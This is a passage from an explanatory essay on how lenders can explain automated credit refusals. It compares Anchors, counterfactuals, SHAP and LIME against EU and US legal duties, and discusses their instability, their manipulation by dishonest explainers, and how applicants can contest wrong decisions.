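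An anchor's precision is the proportion of generated cases meeting its conditions that get the same answer as the original case, and the researchers required 95%. Its coverage is the proportion of all generated cases that meet the conditions. The search begins with an empty rule, which applies to everyone, and adds one condition at a time. It keeps the ten most promising candidates at each stage and samples more cases until it can separate the good ones from the rest with high confidence. It returns the rule with the largest coverage among those that are precise enough.

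Suppose that 60% of the lender's applicants earn less than €45,000, 10% have missed one payment and 20% have recently moved. Suppose also that nobody has missed more than one payment and that the three facts are unrelated. The rule "missed payment and recent move" predicts refusal correctly only 60% of the time, because applicants who earn €45,000 or more are still approved. Adding "income below €45,000" raises the precision to 100%. The longer rule has a coverage of 1.2% of applicants (0.6 × 0.1 × 0.2).

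This is a small behavioural account, so it could help a regulator more than the applicant. She would learn that her three facts together were enough for a refusal, but not whether changing one of them might have prevented it. For a model that predicted whether former prisoners would be rearrested, one anchor included the conditions "male" and "black". That is a good reason to investigate, but it doesn't prove that the model would have treated a white man differently, because an anchor gives sufficient conditions, not necessary ones.

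Ribeiro and colleagues tested the method on 26 students who had taken or were taking a machine learning course. The students saw explanations of a model that predicted whether people earned more than $50,000, then predicted the model's answers for new people or chose "I don't know". After one anchor, all their predictions were right, compared with 68% after one LIME explanation, but they attempted only 43% of the cases, compared with 89% with LIME. They were also faster with the anchor, taking 13 seconds per prediction instead of 28.5. After a second explanation, the accuracy advantage disappeared on this dataset, although it was large on the rearrest data.

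Anchors work badly for people close to a model's decision threshold. In one example, a model placed a man above $50,000 with a probability of only 57%. His anchor had nine conditions, including his age range, occupation and country, and was little more than a copy of his file. A loan applicant who narrowly misses the threshold could get an equally unhelpful rule, even though a small mistake in her data might have decided the result.

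### Searching for the nearest approval

Counterfactual search looks for changes to an applicant's data that would have produced the result they wanted. Wachter, Mittelstadt and Russell (2017), in *Counterfactual Explanations without Opening the Black Box*, give the example of someone who was refused a loan on an income of £30,000 but would have got it on £45,000. They wanted explanations to help people understand a decision, contest it, or get a different result next time, and thought none of these aims required describing the model's internal workings.

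To find a counterfactual x′ for an applicant x, the computer keeps the model fixed and changes the applicant's data. It minimises

λ (f(x′) − y′)² + d(x, x′)

where y′ is the desired score and d is the distance between the real file and the altered one. The computer increases λ until the altered file comes close enough to the desired score. It repeats the search from several random starting points, which can produce several counterfactuals. In the loan example any score of at least 70 would do, so a lender would adapt the first term to treat all such scores as successes.

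The distance formula decides which changes count as small. Wachter and colleagues suggest

d(x, x′) = Σ |xₖ − x′ₖ| / MADₖ

MAD is the median absolute deviation, a measure of how far people typically are from the median. If the MAD for income is €8,000, raising the applicant's income by €10,000 has a distance of 1.25. The formula can't be used for her recent move if most applicants have not moved, because the MAD is then zero, so the lender has to set that distance itself. If it chooses 1, removing the move is the nearest change. If incomes vary more and their MAD is €12,000, the extra income is nearer, at 0.83. The "nearest" counterfactual therefore depends partly on the lender's choices, which is a good reason to report several. Three simple ones in this case are an income of €45,000, no missed payment, and no recent move.

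In an early test, the choice of distance formula affected how sensible the counterfactuals were. The researchers trained a small neural network, with 941 weights, to predict law students' first-year grades from race, earlier grades and an entrance exam. With a simple distance formula, the search suggested fractional values for race. When the researchers restricted race to its two recorded values, the search suggested an earlier grade average of −1.6. The MAD version gave more sensible answers, such as "If your LSAT was 34.0, you would have an average predicted score". For the Black students, it also changed their race to white, which revealed that race affected the predictions. The researchers warn that a counterfactual that leaves race unchanged doesn't prove that race was irrelevant, because it shows only some of the facts on which the result depends.

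Wachter and colleagues presented counterfactuals as a way to avoid conveying a model's logic. In 2025 the Court of Justice of the European Union nevertheless suggested them as one way to give people the information about that logic that the GDPR entitles them to.

### A letter to the applicant

The lender could combine these results with the rule itself in a letter:

> Dear Ms Weber, we have refused your application for a €5,000 loan. A computer program gave it 60 points, and we lend only at 70 or above. No employee reviewed the decision. The program used three facts: your income of €35,000, one missed payment in March, and your recent move. The missed payment lowered your score the most. The program deducts 10 points for a missed payment and another 15 if the person has also moved recently. A move alone does not lower the score. Each €1,000 of yearly income adds one point. You would have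 got the loan with an income of €45,000, or without the missed payment, or without the recent move. A score based on only these three facts can be wrong for people whose other circumstances matter. You can tell us if any of the facts is wrong, give us your view, and ask an employee to review the decision.

The letter would satisfy the main phrases in the laws discussed so far, wherever those laws apply:

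| Law | What it asks for | What the letter gives |
|---|---|---|
| GDPR | "meaningful information about the logic involved" | The three facts, how they combine, and three changes that would have reversed the result |
| Consumer Credit Directive | A clear explanation of the assessment, including the logic and risks of the processing and its effects on the decision | The same, plus the role of the 70-point threshold and a warning about what the score can miss |
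| AI Act, Article 86 | "the role of the AI system" and "the main elements of the decision taken" | The program alone decided, on the basis of the three facts |
| Regulation B | Specific principal reasons that the lender actually scored | Missed payment, recent move and income |

Regulation B requires the least. An American lender could write only "missed payment, recent move, income." Article 86 probably wouldn't cover this consumer loan, but the same wording would suit a business loan. The sentences about how the missed payment and the move combine are the most valuable part of the letter, because the Court of Justice of the European Union expects a GDPR explanation to cover the procedure and principles.

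None of the four methods produced those sentences. The Shapley values helped to identify the main reason, and the search supplied the three changes, but the lender could describe the interaction only because it could read the rule. If the model were unreadable, the lender could run extra tests to look for such combinations. A computer could check the 3,741 pairs formed by the fraud system's 87 variables, but larger combinations soon become too numerous to check. A letter about an unreadable model could still list reasons and possible changes, and a court might accept it, but it might well leave out the combination that mattered.

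The letter also omits the figure −17.5, which would mean nothing to Ms Weber unless she knew about the reference applicant. Górski similarly objects to passing technical output straight to consumers, and adds that such explanations need instructions for use, which can themselves introduce bias.

### Scoring the methods against the AI Act

Sovrano and colleagues tried to work out more systematically which methods suit which legal duties. The legal expert among them read the AI Act's explanation provisions and noted whom each one addresses, what it wants explained, and whether the explanation comes before or after a decision. The team then translated the provisions into technical properties:

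- Faithfulness has three parts here: naming only real influences, leaving out none that matter, and covering the model's full reasoning.
- Robustness means that similar cases get similar explanations and that nobody can easily manipulate them.
- Complexity covers how short and how detailed an explanation is.

On one reading of the EU AI Act, an Article 86 explanation must be faithful, stable and short, but needn't cover the model's full reasoning. The technical documentation that providers prepare under Article 11 must be complete and detailed, but can be long. Articles 13 and 14, on instructions and human oversight, fall in between and require reasonable completeness. This reading suits the different audiences well, though Article 86 doesn't mention properties such as stability.

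The team reviewed 30 surveys, which together covered more than 100 methods, and kept the ten methods that appeared in at least ten surveys. They scored each method from 1 to 5 on seven properties. The table shows how the methods discussed here scored on the five properties relevant under Article 86. DiCE is a program that searches for several different counterfactuals at once.

| Method | Names only real influences | Omits no real influence | Stability | Resists manipulation | Brevity | Article 86 score |
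|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| SHAP | 5 | 5 | 4 | 4 | 3 | 0.80 |
| Anchors | 4 | 3 | 1 | 3 | 5 | 0.68 |
| DiCE | 5 | 3 | 1 | 4 | 4 | 0.67 |
| LIME | 2 | 2 | 1 | 1 | 3 | 0.40 |

The final column is a compliance score between 0 and 1. For each of the three groups of properties, the formula divides the property scores by five and takes a weighted average, with a weight of 1 for mandatory properties, 0.75 for preferable ones and 0.5 for partly required ones. The compliance score is the average of the three group results. SHAP gets 1.0 for faithfulness, 0.8 for robustness and 0.6 for complexity, which average to 0.80. Sovrano and colleagues report only the top three methods for each provision, so the figures for DiCE and LIME here come from applying their formula to the two methods' property scores.

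SHAP also scored highest for Articles 13 and 14 (0.84) and for Article 11 (0.76). RuleSHAP, which builds a set of if-then rules from SHAP values, came second in both cases, with 0.70 for Articles 13 and 14 and 0.73 for Article 11. Anchors and DiCE are unsuitable for Article 11 because they explain single results, and the documentation has to describe the whole system in advance.

These numbers are less precise than they look. Sovrano and colleagues first asked ChatGPT to estimate the property scores, then checked the estimates against the research literature and settled disagreements by rereading it together. They changed every score ChatGPT had proposed, so they didn't just accept its answers, but its drafts were a poor starting point and may still have influenced the final numbers. The scores rank the ten methods against one another, so a 5 doesn't mean that a method is good enough for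 a court. Sovrano and colleagues also say that a high compliance score is not proof of compliance.

The rankings held when the legal weights were changed by up to 0.2. But this check did not vary the property scores, and small changes in those can alter the rankings. If RuleSHAP scored 4 for brevity instead of 3, its Article 86 score would rise from 0.67 to 0.73 and it would overtake Anchors. No single one-point change would remove SHAP's lead.

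A bigger problem is that averaging lets a high score on one criterion offset a low score on a mandatory one. Sovrano and colleagues treat stability as mandatory under Article 86, yet Anchors ranks second with the lowest possible stability score because its rules are short. A court would hardly accept that brevity makes up for an explanation that changes from one run to the next. SHAP's top marks for faithfulness also apply only to exact calculations, and they don't measure whether the lender chose a sensible reference applicant.

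The paper's practical advice depends less on the exact numbers. For Article 86, Sovrano and colleagues recommend using a faithful method such as SHAP to establish the reasons, then adding counterfactual examples or simple rules to make them easier to understand. They want lawyers and engineers to test the scoring on real systems next.

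## How can a computed explanation mislead?

The letter to Ms Weber gave her missed payment as the main reason for the refusal, but that depended on which reference applicant the lender compared her with. If the lender had chosen the one who had also missed a payment, her file, the model and the refusal would have stayed the same. But the Shapley attribution for her missed payment would have changed from −17.5 to 0, and the one for her move from −7.5 to −15. The letter would then have given her move as the main reason. It might have left out the missed payment entirely, although without it she would have scored 85 and got the loan. If the missed payment was a mistake in her file, a letter that left it out would have given her no reason to look for the mistake.

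### Choosing the comparison

The same effect occurs when the reference is a group of people instead of a single applicant. *Post-Hoc Explanations Fail to Achieve their Purpose in Adversarial Contexts* (Bordt, Finck and colleagues, 2022) explains the same prediction about one person twice, using a small made-up dataset with two groups of people. Changing the reference from the person's own group to everyone in the dataset moved almost all of the attribution from one variable to the other.

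Researchers disagree about whether this is a fault. According to *Local Additive Feature Attribution* (2026), each reference gives the answer to a different question, so the dependence is a failure only if a researcher doesn't state the reference or presents the result as the one correct answer. That standard is reasonable for a technical report. In a refusal letter, however, the lender normally lists reasons without saying whom it compared the applicant with, and most readers will take them to be the one correct set of reasons.

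*RelShap* (2026) found that the choice of reference data hardly matters as long as the data resemble those on which the model was trained, and that serious distortions come from skewed or manipulated references. But lenders often compare refused applicants with people who passed or only just passed, a group that is skewed by design. Using the whole population has a drawback too. In an experiment in *VARSHAP* (2025), the SHAP attributions for one unchanged case shifted when the researchers altered data far from it. A lender that took on a new kind of customer might therefore give existing customers different reasons.

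### Running the software again

Even with a fixed model and reference population, SHAP can give different explanations for the same person from one run to the next. The software usually estimates Shapley values by filling in absent variables from a small random sample of other people, and each run can draw a different sample. *Explanation Multiplicity in SHAP* (Hwang, Lee and colleagues, 2026) describes a loan applicant whom the model refused with high confidence in both runs. The top three reasons were the amount of credit, existing credit lines and the length of the loan in the first run, but savings, the state of the current account and credit history in the second.

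Hwang and colleagues tested five kinds of model on four datasets, using samples of 100 people, a size common in SHAP's own tutorials. Across the models and datasets, they found explanations that disagreed about the order of the top reasons. A standard measure of distance between explanations understated this disagreement, because modest changes in the numbers were enough to reorder the top reasons.

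This problem is fairly easy to reduce. Earlier work cited in the paper found more stable results with samples of 1,000. Larger samples take longer, and one of the paper's runs already took about 24 hours to explain 9,000 cases, or roughly ten seconds each. But a lender has to explain only its refusals, so it has time to repeat the calculation and check that the main reasons stay the same.

Retraining a model on the same data can change which feature an explanation ranks first. In *The Attribution Impossibility*, Caraker, Arnold and Rhoads (2026) consider a credit model that uses both income and the debt-to-income ratio. The two are closely related, so the model can rely on either. Over 20 retrainings, SHAP can rank income first about half the time and the debt-to-income ratio first the other half. Caraker, Arnold and Rhoads also surveyed 77 public datasets and found unstable rankings in 68%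 of them.

They also proved that no ranking of such variables can reflect each model, stay the same after retraining and avoid ties. If two equally good models rely on the variables in opposite orders, a ranking that reflects both models has to change between them. They suggest averaging the attributions of at least 25 models, which reduces ranking reversals to below 1% but reports ties between interchangeable variables.

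The average is useful to a bank studying its lending in general. It is less suitable for a refusal letter, because the applicant's refusal came from only one of the 25 models, and EU law entitles her to the procedure "actually applied". If retraining really made the bank's model rely on a different variable, a different explanation is correct. The instability is then a troubling feature of the model itself, because chance in the training decided which of two reasons counted against her.

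*SHAP Stability in Credit Risk Management* (2025), a study of credit card defaults in Taiwan, found that the variables with the most and the least predictive power kept fairly stable ranks across models, while the ranks of the others varied widely. In a notice with four reasons, the first may therefore be more dependable than the third or fourth.

### When methods disagree

A lender that tries several explanation methods will often get conflicting explanations. Krishna, Han and colleagues interviewed 25 data scientists at American technology and finance companies for *The Disagreement Problem in Explainable Machine Learning* (2022), and 21 of them had often run into such conflicts. One interviewee had seen a bankruptcy count towards a loan refusal in one explanation and against the refusal in another.

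The researchers then compared six attribution methods on four datasets. For a neural network trained on COMPAS data about criminal defendants, they measured how similarly each pair of methods ranked seven input variables. In 10 of the 15 pairs, the rankings ran in opposite directions for multiple defendants. They also showed conflicting explanations to another group of about 25 practitioners and researchers. In 86% of the responses, participants relied on arbitrary rules, such as picking a favourite method, or admitted they didn't know what to do.

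The problem persisted in a 2026 credit-risk study, *Accurate Ensembles, Fragile Narratives*, where SHAP and LIME agreed on eight of the ten most important variables but ranked them differently. LIME's top variable, owning a home, came eleventh under SHAP. A lender limited to four reasons could produce quite different notices depending on which method it used.

SHAP and LIME can disagree without either being wrong, because they measure different things. LIME's results also change with the size of the neighbourhood it uses. *Reckoning with the Disagreement Problem* (2023) proposes training models so that the methods agree more. This would reduce some confusion for developers, but agreement would then be weaker evidence that an explanation is right, because developers would have trained the models to produce it.

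### What the impossibility theorem rules out

Bilodeau, Jaques and colleagues (2022), in *Impossibility Theorems for Feature Attribution*, proved a limit on what anyone can infer from an attribution. Their theorem covers every method with two properties, and SHAP has both:

- Completeness: the attributions add up to the difference between the model's output for this person and its average output for the reference data.
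- Linearity: if the model just adds up a separate function of each variable, each attribution depends only on that variable's own function.

The theorem also assumes that the variable can take a continuous range of values around the applicant's, and that the reference data include values outside the range in question. It further assumes that the type of model is flexible enough to combine any behaviour near the applicant with simple, piecewise linear behaviour further away. Neural networks of reasonable size are flexible enough, but linear models are not, and attributions describe linear models correctly.

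Now suppose someone sees only the attribution for income and wants to know whether a higher income would raise the score or lower it. Call the chance of recognising a rising score the sensitivity, and the chance of recognising a falling score the specificity, each measured for the model on which the person does worst. Under the two assumptions,

specificity ≤ 1 − sensitivity

Tossing a coin gives 0.5 for both, which already reaches this limit. No way of reading the attribution can guarantee anything better.

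Suppose, for example, that two lenders score applicants on income alone. Lender A's score rises by one point for every €1,000. Lender B's score falls by one point per €1,000 between €30,000 and €40,000, then rises by three points per €1,000. Both give 60 points at €35,000 and 70 points at €45,000. If each lender compares an applicant on €35,000 with someone on €45,000, both get an attribution of −10 for income. But earning €3,000 more would raise the applicant's score to 63 at lender A and lower it to 57 at lender B.

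Lender B's rule is odd, and a lender can prevent it by requiring that the score never fall as income rises. The theorem concerns the worst case, not how often attributions mislead in practice. To find out, Bilodeau and colleagues trained ten neural networks on each of eight standard datasets, including one on credit approval. They tested whether attributions showed which direction of change would help and which variables the output was sensitive to. SHAP was close to random guessing in almost every test. LIME and other local methods did much better on some tabular datasets but failed on others.

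The researchers recommend changing the input and running the model again instead. If the output can't change too abruptly, about 20,000 runs are enough to test whether a 5% change in any of ten variables can move the output by more than 1%. This test detects such an effect more than 90% of the time, without false alarms. The lender needs only one run to find out whether Ms Weber would have got the loan without the missed payment.

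### Does SHAP deserve its top marks?

SHAP has mathematical guarantees that LIME lacks, but even an exact Shapley calculation can omit a real influence. If Ms Weber is compared with someone who has also missed a payment, SHAP assigns zero to her missed payment, even though it lowered her score by 25 points. Sovrano and colleagues gave SHAP top marks for faithfulness, but their 5 out of 5 for omitting no real influence is therefore too generous. In Bilodeau and colleagues' experiments, LIME also did better than SHAP on some tasks that matter to a person who wants a different result next time.

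SHAP can still help a lender draw up a shortlist of reasons. The lender should then check each reason by changing that variable, both by itself and together with the others on the list, and rerunning the model. The lender shouldn't rely on SHAP values alone to advise an applicant on what to change.

Technical measures of faithfulness are also weak evidence of whether an explanation helps the people who use it. In *Rethinking XAI Evaluation*, Oliveira e Silva, Jesus and colleagues (2026) compared eight versions of Shapley attribution in 3,735 case reviews by 37 participants, including professional fraud analysts. None of the versions made reviewers more accurate than they were without an explanation, but explanations consistently made them more confident. The versions that scored well on faithfulness or brevity were not reliably the ones reviewers found clear.

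### Hiding a discriminatory rule

The lender is honest in all these cases, but Slack, Hilgard and colleagues (2019), in *Fooling LIME and SHAP*, studied how a dishonest lender could hide discrimination. They built models that decided real cases purely on race or gender. LIME and SHAP explain a model by running it on made-up people, who often look different from real ones, and the models switched to harmless variables when the input looked made-up. The table shows how often the sensitive variable was no longer ranked as the top reason when the disguise used a single harmless variable.

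| Data | Real basis of the decision | LIME | SHAP |
|---|---|---|---|
| 6,172 defendants (COMPAS) | Race | 100% | 84% |
| 1,994 US communities | Share of white residents | 100% | 100% |
| 1,000 German borrowers | Gender | 91% | 85% |

SHAP was somewhat harder to deceive than LIME. With two decoys, the disguise worked in only about 70% of cases on the first two datasets. The models designed to deceive SHAP also reproduced the discriminatory rule in only 75% to 91% of real cases, while those designed to deceive LIME always did. Even so, SHAP's score of 4 out of 5 for resisting manipulation in the AI Act assessment makes sense only relative to LIME's 1.

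A more recent study, *Evaluating the Ability of Explanations to Disambiguate Models in a Rashomon Set* (2026), repeated the attack and tested a new measure of explanation quality as a possible defence. The new measure always scored the correct explanation above the misleading ones, whereas an older measure sometimes scored a misleading one higher. This result is encouraging, but it covers only one known form of attack.

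The COMPAS model labelled African American defendants high-risk and everyone else low-risk. A much simpler check, counting its real decisions by race, would have revealed this whatever the explanations showed.

### An explainer with something to lose

A lender can mislead without disguising its model by choosing among true explanations. Bordt and colleagues found more than 100 different counterfactual explanations for each person in the German borrowers' data. *On the Definition and Detection of Cherry-Picking in Counterfactual Explanations* (2026) points out that a provider can often pick one that avoids a sensitive variable. Ms Weber's lender could tell her only that an income of €45,000 would have got her the loan. That is true, but it would draw her attention away from a missed payment that she might be able to dispute.

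Bordt and colleagues argue that post-hoc explanations are unsuitable whenever the explainer and the recipient have opposing interests. A developer looking for faults in her own model wants the most revealing explanation, but a bank facing a possible complaint wants one that nobody can contest. The bank can choose the explanation method, its settings, the reference data and even the model. In one test, two models agreed on 94% of their predictions, yet SHAP gave a different explanation of the same prediction for each model. Bordt and colleagues think a complicated model has no single true reason for a decision, so an outsider can't show that the bank picked the wrong explanation.

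The argument is convincing about rankings of reasons, but it goes too far if it means that no explanation can be wrong. Anyone with access to the model can check whether the statement "You would have got the loan without the missed payment" is true. A bank can select among such statements, but it can't make a false one true by changing the reference group. The experiments show what a bank could do, but they don't measure how many banks do it.

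The objection is much stronger when an explanation is used to prove that a model is fair. Popoola and Sheppard (2026), in *Fairness of Explanations in Artificial Intelligence (AI)*, surveyed more than 300 publications and concluded that post-hoc methods can't certify that a model applies the same reasoning to different groups. An explanation that doesn't mention race or gender should therefore not count as evidence that the model ignores them.

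### Fixing the choices in advance, or letting someone else make them

One remedy is for the lender to commit to a method, a reference group and a sample size before anyone complains. This would stop it from picking whichever explanation suits it in a particular case, but it could still choose a policy that suits it in general. For example, if the lender always compares women with approved women, gender will get an attribution of zero in every explanation, even if the model gives women lower scores. Someone outside the lender would therefore have to examine the policy too.

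An independent body could also compute the explanations itself. This would remove the conflict of interest, but the explanations would still depend on the reference and still have the limits that Bilodeau and colleagues proved. Disguised models could also deceive an outside examiner who used standard software and tested the model on made-up people. Bordt and colleagues conclude that an examiner who can query the model should ignore the company's explanations and test the model directly, for example by comparing its decisions across groups on data the examiner chooses.

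That is good advice for finding discrimination, but it doesn't give Ms Weber her reasons. An examiner could take the more modest step of rerunning her file with each change the letter mentions, and could also try the changes it leaves out.

### What an interpretable model costs

Rudin, the computer scientist whose team built readable models for predicting reoffending, would avoid post-hoc explanations altogether in high-stakes decisions. According to Slack and colleagues, she objects that these explanations may not be faithful to the model and that they present correlations instead of the original computation. With an interpretable model, a lender can hand over the rule itself. Sovrano and colleagues didn't include this option in their comparison because they assessed only methods for explaining models that people can't read.

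Recent studies mostly find that readable models are slightly less accurate. *Evaluating Explanation Methods by the Predictors They Induce* (2026) compared an unreadable model with an additive one, which shows the effect of each variable as a separate curve. When given pairs of cases, one with the outcome in question and one without, the unreadable model ranked 91.7% of pairs correctly and the additive model 90.0%. The study leans towards keeping the more accurate model and explaining it afterwards, because a simple predictor built from the explanations came close to the original. But a close match on average does little to help an applicant in a case where the predictor and the model differ.

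Interpretable rules can perform worse mainly in difficult cases. *When Should AI Decide, Defer, and Deviate?* (2026) tested such rules for deciding whether to use donated kidneys. The rules settled 93.5% of cases, and the average cost of the decisions, including errors, was 9.1% higher than with XGBoost, a method that combines many decision trees. Most of the increase came from kidneys that passed only one of two separate checks. There was almost no increase where both checks supported a rule's decision. A lender could copy this design by using readable rules for clear cases and giving the rest to a loan officer.

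Newer designs narrow the accuracy gap further, though "interpretable" can mean different things. *XNNTab* (2025), a neural network built to be readable, matched XGBoost on some datasets and fell slightly behind on others. *Interpretable Tabular Foundation Models via In-Context Kernel Regression* (2026) came within 0.2% of the accuracy of the model it was based on, averaged over 55 datasets. Its method shows how much weight each past case had in a prediction. An auditor could use those weights, but a loan applicant would learn only which earlier customers she resembled, and the bank probably could not show her their files.

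For ordinary consumer credit, losing one or two percentage points of accuracy seems acceptable if applicants get reasons they can check, as people now can with SCHUFA's new score. The case for accepting that loss is weaker where an error can kill someone or waste a usable organ. Accuracy also matters to credit applicants, because some of the extra mistakes will be refusing people who would have repaid.

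Bordt and colleagues expected interpretable models to be harder to manipulate, but knew of no research testing them against a dishonest explainer. A lender with a readable scorecard must still choose which reasons to put in a short notice, and its choice can depend on the reference group. But if the lender also gives the applicant the full scorecard, she can see what the notice left out.

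## Does an explanation help a person overturn a wrong decision?

Suppose Ms Weber's lender is honest and its letter is accurate. According to the letter, she would have got the loan with an income of €45,000, or without the missed payment in March. She could use the first statement for recourse, by accepting the refusal, finding a better-paid job and applying again. The second could help her with contestation. If she paid on time and the lender's record is wrong, her true score is 85, which is above the threshold of 70, so the lender should reverse its decision instead of advising her on how to improve.

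Article 22 of the GDPR protects the right to contest an automated decision, but research on explanations has concentrated on recourse. *Explainable AI Isn't Enough! Rethinking Algorithmic Contestability* (Freiesleben, Meding and König, 2026) attributes this to the lack of a clear definition of contestation and proposes one.

### What makes a decision wrong

Their definition is based on the decision-maker's own aims. A lender wants to lend to people who will repay, so it makes a mistake by its own standard if it refuses someone who would have repaid or approves someone who would not. Such a decision is "normatively contestable".

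The lender can't know whether a person will repay, so it has to rely on probabilities. Let p(x) be the true probability that a person with the facts x repays, and let τ be the lender's threshold. On those facts, the correct decision is to approve if p(x) > τ. But the lender doesn't know p(x), so it approves if p̂(x̃) > τ, where p̂ is a model's estimate and x̃ is the lender's record of the facts. If this decision differs from the correct one, it is "epistemically contestable", which means that the lender misjudged what the facts support.

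Suppose that 60 of every 100 people with the same file would repay a loan, and that the lender approves only applicants whose probability of repayment is above 70%. Refusing all 100 is epistemically correct but normatively wrong for the 60 who would repay. Those 60 could object that the threshold is too strict, but Freiesleben and colleagues leave such disputes aside and ask only whether the lender has followed its own principles.

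They add two weaker levels, which concern errors somewhere in the neighbourhood of the person's case:

| Level | What is wrong | What can show it |
|---|---|---|
| Normatively contestable | The person would have repaid | Facts that the model did not consider |
| Epistemically contestable | The person's true facts support approval | Errors in the recorded data; equally good models that disagree |
| Somewhere contestable | The decision is wrong for this file or a similar one | Counterfactuals and Anchors |
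| Somewhere inaccurate | The estimated probability is wrong for this file or a similar one | LIME |

### Why a strange explanation isn't enough

Most people expect similar applicants to get the same answer, and don't expect asking for more money to improve an applicant's chances. Selbst and Barocas argued that an explanation can reveal a fault in the model by clashing with such intuitions. Freiesleben and colleagues found such a clash in a decision tree they trained on the records of 1,000 German borrowers. The tree rejected an applicant who had asked to borrow 1,344, but would have approved a request for 1,382.

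If both requests deserve the same answer, the tree was wrong about one of them, but the counterfactual doesn't show which. The lender could reply that the refusal was right and that approving the larger loan would have been the mistake. The tree was a poor model, because it was right 68% of the time and approving everyone would have been right 70% of the time. But its overall accuracy doesn't tell us whether this applicant should have got the loan.

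Freiesleben and colleagues construct a case in which the lender's reply would be correct. In a slightly adapted version, the lender approves anyone whose estimated probability of repaying is above 50%, but its model doubles the true probability of everyone below that level. A person with a true probability of 20% is estimated at 40% and refused a loan. A very similar person with a true probability of 26% is estimated at 52% and approved. The lender's mistake was to approve the second person, so the first has no claim to a loan.

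Anchors have the same weakness. A person may think her savings should be enough for approval, while the anchor shows that her long loan term and the state of her current account were enough for refusal. If she is right, the model misjudges someone who fits both descriptions, but not necessarily her.

LIME provides even weaker evidence. If its simple model fits the lender's model well enough, LIME can show that the lender's model lowers its estimate where it should raise it, which proves that some nearby estimate is wrong. But every decision could still be right. For example, if the model estimates 80% for a person whose true probability is 60%, and the threshold is 50%, the lender approves her either way.

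Nearly every model makes some errors, so finding one in a similar case is a reason to examine a decision more closely, but not to reverse it.

### Three better kinds of evidence

A receipt for the March payment would help Ms Weber far more than a strange explanation. The lender's own model gives 85 points for the correct facts, so the lender can't maintain the refusal without doubting its model. But the error must have changed the decision. If the lender had instead recorded her income as €35,000 when it was €38,000, her correct score would be 63 and the refusal would stand. An applicant therefore needs to see the data the lender used and find out what result the model gives for the corrected data. Freiesleben and colleagues propose letting people run the model on a limited number of alternative inputs.

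Here the contrast with explainable AI is less sharp than the paper's title suggests. "You would have got the loan without the missed payment" is a counterfactual explanation, and it is also the result of the test that Ms Weber needs. The receipt proves that the record is wrong, but she also needs the counterfactual to show that the error changed the decision.

A second kind of evidence comes from other models. Developers make many choices that the data don't dictate, such as the random numbers with which training starts. Different choices can produce models that are equally accurate overall but disagree about one person. Suppose the lender trains 100 such models, of which 60 would refuse an applicant and 40 would approve her. If approval is correct, 60 models are wrong about her, and if refusal is correct, 40 are. Either way, a model picked at random has at least a 40% chance of being wrong.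 In general, provided that the input data are correct,

chance of a wrong decision ≥ the smaller of the two shares

This is a good argument for having a person review the case, but a weaker one for reversing the decision. The smaller share can't exceed one half, so the formula can't show that a refusal is more likely wrong than right. Agreement among the models doesn't prove them right either, since they may all have learned the same mistake. Freiesleben and colleagues also want the lender to sample the models at random, without regard to the applicant's file, which would prevent the lender from picking models that agree with its decision.

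The third kind is facts that the model never considered. For example, a student whom a detection program accuses of cheating can produce handwritten notes and earlier drafts. Suppose Ms Weber did miss the payment, but only because her bank closed her old account a day early when she moved. The lender's rule does not take that fact into account, and nobody has calculated how many points it is worth. She therefore has to persuade an employee that this fact changes her chance of repaying.

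Freiesleben and colleagues support this kind of contestation with a proof that, when predictions are ideal, using more facts never increases the expected number of wrong decisions. But this is guaranteed only for a threshold of 50%. If every applicant has a 72% chance of repaying and the lender requires more than 70%, it approves everyone, and 28% of its decisions are wrong. Another fact might then divide the applicants into two equal groups, with repayment chances of 80% and 64%. The lender would refuse the second group, and the share of wrong decisions would rise to 42%, because most of the people it refused would have repaid. The lender still benefits if a default costs it much more than a lost customer, as its high threshold implies. More information therefore helps the lender, but not necessarily applicants as a group. An individual applicant can still benefit, since she will normally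 volunteer only the facts that favour her.

Some wrong decisions can't be contested, because the evidence that they are wrong doesn't exist yet. One example in the paper is a loan applicant who looks certain to default but would later win the lottery and repay.

### Does EU law already provide this evidence?

Freiesleben and colleagues say people arguably have a right to all three kinds of evidence when the GDPR's rules on automated decisions apply. The argument is strongest for the input data, which people can already demand under Article 15. The right to express a point of view supports letting people submit new facts, but it doesn't oblige the lender to accept them.

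A right to test alternative inputs is plausible but less certain. The Court of Justice accepted counterfactual explanations in *Dun & Bradstreet Austria*, but it didn't say that the person may choose which change to test.

The claim to information is weakest when it concerns rival models, meaning other models that are equally good. Freiesleben and colleagues base this claim on recital 71, which is non-binding and calls for appropriate statistical procedures and measures to minimise errors. But the rival models weren't part of the procedure that the lender "actually applied". The German SCHUFA rulings of October 2026 denied claimants information about the model's scientific soundness, so claimants probably also have no right to learn how often equally good models disagree.

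The paper acknowledges that all this could be expensive for lenders and might expose trade secrets, but argues that an organisation that can't help people contest a decision should perhaps not automate it.

### Which mistakes can a counterfactual reveal?

In *Counterfactual Explanations and the Scope of Contestability*, Huang and Grote (2026) require only that an explanation provide enough evidence to trigger a review, which is a lower standard than enough evidence to overturn the decision. How well a counterfactual meets this standard depends on the type of mistake.

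Counterfactuals are most useful for challenging discrimination. If an applicant would have been interviewed had he been white, with everything else unchanged, he has grounds to complain even if the model predicts job performance accurately. The counterfactual is about his own case and the fault is the use of his race, so the objection about errors "somewhere" doesn't apply.

A person contesting a decision will often need more than a counterfactual explanation. Huang and Grote discuss Kyle Behm, whose discrimination case concerned personality tests used to screen applicants for low-skilled service jobs. Even if Behm had learned that a better test result would have got him an interview, he would still have had to show that his bipolar disorder had lowered the result and that the disorder was irrelevant to the work.

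Discrimination can also depend on a combination of characteristics. A model might reject a woman who is not white, and still reject her if only her race or only her sex were different, but accept a white man with the same qualifications. With five characteristics that each have two values, there are 31 combinations of changes to check.

A model can also be accurate in general but wrong about an unusual person. In an invented example, a hospital's model predicts that a man has a high risk of chronic fatigue, and he is told that the prediction would have been different if he were not vegan. The model has presumably learned a link between vegan diets and iron deficiency. But he has thalassaemia, a blood disorder that tends to leave people with too much iron, so the link doesn't apply to him. The counterfactual gives him a valuable clue that the prediction is wrong, but he needs some medical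 knowledge to recognise it.

Counterfactuals are an inefficient way to find errors in the data, because the one a person receives may not involve the incorrect entry. Huang and Grote instead recommend asking people whether their records are correct and up to date. If the lender asked before deciding, it could avoid the wrongful refusal.

A single counterfactual may not both show a person how to get a better decision and help her contest the one she received. Useful advice concerns things she can change, but a discrimination claim usually concerns things she can't easily change, such as her race or age. Huang and Grote want affected people to put several questions of their own to the model, so that lenders can't disclose only convenient counterfactuals.

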